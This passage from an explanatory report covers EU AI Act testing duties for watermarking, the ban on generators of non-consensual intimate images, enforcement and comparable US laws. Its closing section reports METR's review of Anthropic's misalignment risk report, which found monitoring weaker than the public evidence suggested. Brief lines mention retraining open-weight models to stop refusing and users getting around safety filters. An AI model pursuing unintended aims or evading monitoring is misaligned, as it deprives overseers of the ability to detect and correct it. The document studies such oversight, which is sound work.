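| European Commission guidelines | No | The provider follows the Commission's reading of the law, though a court may read it differently |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the product is unlawful on a point the standard covers has to show why. Under the amended AI Act, some manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI may also assess their own products, but only if they have applied harmonised standards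 or equivalent common specifications.

Codes of practice are weaker because, according to Recital 41 of the European Union regulation that amended the Act, they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. An authority can find that a signatory has broken the law if its watermark fails, even if the signatory followed every measure in the transparency code.

The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 50, dated 8 May, were non-binding and also covered duties that the code doesn't address. The draft has a section on the effects of following a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate (European Commission, 2026). Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published the guidelines on 20 July.

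Harmonised standards would give providers the most certainty, but they are late. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Those standards would not settle how to test an ordinary image generator or chatbot, because most of these aren't high-risk systems under the AI Act. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute, because it covers an organisation's procedures and not the performance of its products.

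### The transparency code and its signatories

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which involved three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. Providers can sign its first section, on marking and detection, and deployers can sign its second, on labelling deepfakes and some published texts.

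The Commission presents predictability as the main benefit of signing the code. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 but has to choose its own way of showing that it does.

According to Belfiore (2026) in *IA générative*, Google confirmed in July that it had signed the code. In August, Dentsu announced that it was the first global marketing and advertising group to sign. Companies that sign promise to follow the code, but their signatures are not evidence of how well their marks survive.

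After the code was published, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to assess whether following it was adequate to ensure compliance with Article 50. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, the amended Act lets it adopt binding common rules instead. A favourable assessment would strengthen a signatory's position but would not create a presumption of conformity.

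The code uses "will" for measures that signatories must meet to comply with Article 50, and that authorities will monitor. It uses "encouraged" and "may" for optional measures. For example, signatories "will" test their marks, but they "may" bring in independent experts to help.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems released from that date on. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could put a publicly readable tag in each picture that shows which company's detector to use, or a group of them could run a shared detector. Without such an arrangement, a newspaper would have to submit a suspicious picture to one company's detector after another.

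### Measure 4.2

Measure 4.2 contains the code's main rules on testing. Before release "and regularly thereafter", signatories test under conditions representative of real-world use whether their marking and detection meet the code's requirements. Until recognised methods emerge, in particular methods endorsed by the EU's AI Office, they use internal benchmarks and the industry's best practices. They also monitor substantiated shortcomings and correct them.

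A company that builds an application on another company's model may rely on the model provider's test results if those tests meet the same conditions, but it remains responsible for the outcome. Suppose a provider has shown that its watermark survives compression, and a greeting-card company's application shrinks every picture and adds a border. The provider's results don't cover those changes, so the card company needs at least a small test of its finished pictures.

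Signatories may also run tests under an authority's supervision in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme for trying out new systems. This could help a small company that doesn't know what an authority will accept. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, eight months after the grace period ends.

Under the code, quality is judged "holistically", across all the marks together. For example, if people share 1,000 marked pictures, 400 might keep their metadata, and the detector might find the watermark in 900. If the two kinds of loss are independent, 60 pictures will lose both marks, and the combined detection rate will be 94%. But heavy editing may destroy both marks at once. If all 100 pictures with a damaged watermark have also lost their metadata, the combined rate is only 90%. A provider therefore has to test both marks on the same pictures. It should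 also record the results for each mark separately, because someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can easily strip the metadata.

The code also allows a signatory to replace the usual two layers of marking with other techniques, possibly a single one, if they perform at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the signatory may support its case with documented internal tests, which authorities can review. A company that wants to drop a layer would therefore design its own test to justify doing so, so an authority should look closely at which alterations the company chose and how strong they were.

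### What the measure leaves open

Measure 4.2 doesn't define "regularly". A company that tested once a year could claim to comply, even if it had replaced its generator four times between tests. Testing after each change, and at least every few months, would be easier to defend.

The measure also doesn't include a minimum sample or a pass mark. It requires signatories to "report on the performances" of their marking but doesn't specify who should receive the report. An authority can request a description of compliance, but this only has to be "high-level". The code doesn't require signatories to publish their shortcomings.

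The code's privacy rules also make some shortcomings harder to investigate. When someone uploads a picture to a detector, the provider must delete it immediately after the check and may not keep an exact copy. This protects a journalist who uploads a confidential photograph, but if the detector misses a mark, the provider may have nothing left to examine. The code allows opt-in feedback, so the provider can ask users who suspect a mistake to submit the picture for investigation. Because these pictures are collected only when a user suspects a mistake, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

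People who use the detector can keep their own record of its results. On request, signatories must provide a digitally signed result that contains a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the picture. An editor could keep this file with the original picture. If the company later updated its detector and got a different result, the editor could prove what the earlier result was.

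### When an image generator is unlawful

The ban in Article 5(1a), which took effect on 2 December 2026, sets out two situations in which a provider may not release a system that generates intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even a perfect watermark does not make an intimate image of a real person lawful.

In one case, the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material, as with an app sold for undressing strangers in photographs. Under recital 12, a company that wants to offer a tool for making intimate images of consenting real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate each person's consent.

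The other situation concerns general-purpose generators and arises when two conditions are both met. First, the system's design, training or functions make the forbidden output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. A capable generator is therefore lawful if it has good measures, as is a generator without measures that can't produce realistic people at all.

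The Act does not set how often an outcome must occur to count as "reproducible". If a request produces a forbidden picture 3% of the time, a persistent user will almost certainly get one, so it would be hard to argue that the outcome isn't reproducible. An average over thousands of different requests could hide such a request. A provider should take the test requests that were most successful at producing forbidden pictures, repeat each one many times, and record its rate.

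"Significant technical modification" is harder to interpret for a model with downloadable weights. Retraining such a model to stop refusing requests is quick and cheap, which suggests that the modification isn't significant. But it changes the model's parameters, which is more technical than rewording a request.

The ban on use is narrower and applies only to a deployer who uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A photographer who accidentally gets a nude picture while editing a portrait doesn't break it, but the provider may still be in breach if such accidents are foreseeable and its measures are inadequate.

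### What "demonstrably" means for tests

To be adequate under Recital 12, preventive measures must align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output in each specific case. The provider must account for known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways of getting around the measures. The word "demonstrably" appears only in the recital, which guides interpretation, while the binding article uses "reliably prevent". A provider that has never tested its measures would struggle to show that they meet either standard.

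Neither passage lists the evidence a provider needs. The wording suggests the following.

| Wording | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| "Reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" | Results with the measures off, and success rates for repeated requests |
| "Without requiring significant technical modification" | Attempts by ordinary users on each route to the product and, for public weights, tests of retrained copies |
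| "Reasonable" for the specific system | An explanation of why the measures suit a hosted or a downloadable product |
| "State-of-the-art" | A comparison with the measures and results of similar products |
| "Demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" | The same requests with the measures off and on, with exact counts |
| "Correct observed or reported misuse" | Dated records of complaints, repairs and retests |

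A hypothetical provider tests its generator on photographs of consenting adults. With the safety measures off, 3,000 requests produce 1,140 forbidden images. With the measures on, the same requests produce none, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% if the requests are independent. This is good evidence that the measures greatly reduce failures. The provider then asks 200 adults without technical training to spend ten minutes each trying to get a forbidden image. Three succeed, a rate of 1.5% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 4.3%.

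Whether 1.5% is "sufficiently" low is a legal judgement, and the Act sets no threshold. An authority could reasonably ask what the provider did about the three methods that worked. If the provider blocked all three, tested variations of them and kept the results, it also has evidence for the last row of the table. If it released the generator without changing anything, its test shows that it knew of a way round the measures.

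The grader also has to apply the legal definition. The ban covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, and recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts aren't visible. A picture of a colleague in a bikini may be humiliating and may break other laws, but it falls outside this ban. The Reuters figures for Grok therefore don't show how often it produced images that the Act now covers. Reuters' comparison with three other chatbots is still a useful model for gathering evidence about the state of the art.

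Some edits of nude photographs are lawful and belong among the harmless cases. Article 5(1b) exempts changes to existing intimate material, such as replacing the background, that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity shown. A provider may still refuse these edits, but it should count the refusals as false alarms when it reports how precisely its filter follows the law.

*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that national law may protect people authorised to test for child sexual abuse material. Providers without this protection will have to rely more on indirect evidence.

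### Draft guidelines, inspectors and fines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day the ban took effect. They complement its existing guidelines on prohibited practices and are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The final wording may differ, and guidelines can't change what the Act requires. A provider planning its tests now should tie each one to the words of Article 5(1a) and recital 12, then check the plan against the final guidelines.

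National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can request information, inspect premises and make a company's commitments binding. The Commission also has powers over AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms, where it starts its examination with the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. For a product such as Grok on X, the quality of those documents therefore matters under both that Act and the AI Act.

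People who think a provider has broken the ban can complain to an authority or go directly to court, so the provider's records matter outside official inspections too. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself may have the picture and the date, while the provider has the logs, the test results and any earlier complaints about the same fault.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the ban, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the marking rules. For each breach, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for an unlawful generator or €60 million for missing marks. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the limits would be €700,000 and €300,000.

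### Other rules on testing and reporting

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its strictest part concerns models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose failures could cause widespread harm. According to Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, developers of these models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The amended AI Act expressly allows developers to rely on this code if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the provision on codes for marking doesn't include a similar sentence.

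This code also covers who in a company is responsible for the evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities under Commitment 8: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a product manager might own the risk that a model will help with a cyberattack. A risk team would help manage and monitor that risk, internal auditors would check whether the controls work, and a board committee would oversee them all. The developer must describe the arrangement in its safety framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The separation is useful because a manager who wants to release a model soon is badly placed to judge whether its tests were good enough.

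The code gives developers two days to file a first incident report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The AI Act has its own reporting rules for high-risk systems. The Commission published draft guidance on those rules in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

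In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests actions organisations can take before and after release, including adversarial testing, tracking the origin of content, and recording incidents. It also warns that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use a system. NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring the profile, but a customer or a court might use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

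Several states require more of the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

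| Rules | What is tested | When | By whom | What developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU transparency code | Marks and detectors | Before release and regularly afterwards | Provider, with outside experts optional | Test performance; a description of compliance if an authority asks |
| EU ban on intimate and child abuse images | Measures against forbidden output, with no set test | No set schedule | No set tester | No routine report, but authorities can demand information |
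| EU code for general-purpose models | Systemic risks and the measures against them | Before release and during use | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | A report on each model to the AI Office; serious incidents in 2 to 15 days |
| NIST profile | Risks relevant to the organisation | Before and after release | The organisation, ideally with independent reviewers | Nothing compulsory |
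| California | Catastrophic risks | Before releasing a new frontier model | Developer, which discloses the role of any outside evaluators | A framework and summaries of risk assessments; incidents in 15 days |
| New York | Severe risks covered by the developer's framework | As the framework provides, from 2027 | Developer | A framework; incidents in 72 hours |
| Illinois | Severe risks covered by the developer's framework | As the framework provides, from 2027 | Developer, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar disclosures to California's |

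The state laws wouldn't help much with the image generator or the counselling chatbot. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that mishandles conversations with suicidal users one at a time could do a lot of harm without reaching that level.

The deadline for reporting an incident generally starts when the developer learns of it, so a short deadline is less demanding than it looks. Rules on monitoring therefore matter at least as much as the number of days allowed.

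### Objections to the EU rules

Some industry lawyers object that the transparency code's testing duties go beyond the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires effective marking but doesn't mention regular tests, staff training or corrective action. The Commission replies that the code adds no obligations and that signing is voluntary.

The Commission has the better argument on testing itself. A provider can't know whether its marks are reliable and robust without testing them, and an old result soon stops applying to a product that keeps changing. The objection is stronger for some of the details. Article 50(2) requires interoperable marking, but the deadline of 2 February 2027 and the duty to offer signed detection results come from the code. The code nevertheless treats these "will" measures as necessary for a signatory's compliance with the law. A company that considers them excessive can decline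 to sign, but it then gives up the more predictable enforcement that the Commission promises.

Other critics complain that providers assess their own work. Under Measure 4.2, a provider writes the benchmark, runs it, grades the results and decides which outside reports count as substantiated. It could choose easy test conditions and report excellent figures without stating anything false.

The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give authorities, researchers, journalists and civil society organisations free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. A university team could make 5,000 pictures with a company's generator, crop and compress them, and publish how many marks the detector missed. It could also submit 50,000 ordinary photographs to measure false alarms. A company that expects such tests has less reason to make its detector look better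 than it is in its own tests.

This check is weaker for text, because providers may restrict the detectors for plain text to verified experts. It isn't available for measures against intimate images, because outsiders can't switch off a company's filters to see what difference the filters make, and in some countries they risk prosecution if a test succeeds. An authority would need to run its own tests of those measures or order independent ones.

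The third complaint is that the terms are too vague. A small company has to guess how much testing is enough to satisfy words like "regularly", "substantiated", "reasonable" and "sufficiently reduce". A large company can hire lawyers to defend a lenient interpretation, and an authority may hesitate to fine anyone for missing an undefined target.

Fixed detection rates would have their own problems. A rule that detectors must find 95% of marks might be easy to meet for large photographs and impossible for short texts, and it could become too lenient for both after a year or two of progress. Providers might also design their marks to pass the official test and neglect other alterations. It would be better to standardise the test method first. The AI Office could endorse a common set of alterations, with fixed strengths and minimum sample sizes. Companies' results would then be comparable, and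 authorities could see what good products achieve before deciding what to require. The AI Office could set the required rate when it reviews the code, which it plans to do at least every two years.

### What an outside review adds

Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which here means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

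METR's best guess was that the risk was as low as Anthropic said, but it attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do and gave less credit to Anthropic's safety measures and alignment training. The difference matters because the low risk may not last once a more capable model arrives, as with an image generator that is safe only because it draws faces badly.

METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Companies can overlook this weakness in their own reports because they hoped for the reassuring result.

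Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers who work only from published material can therefore be too optimistic, even if everything in it is true. Auditors could make the same mistake under a rule that gives them no right to see unpublished failures.

The review is limited evidence because it represents one organisation's judgement of one part of a report. It concerns catastrophic risks, so it does not show whether Claude responds well to a user in crisis. METR also cannot make Anthropic correct anything. An authority enforcing the AI Act can order corrections and impose fines, but it would need staff who can recognise, as METR did, when a sound conclusion is based on weak tests.
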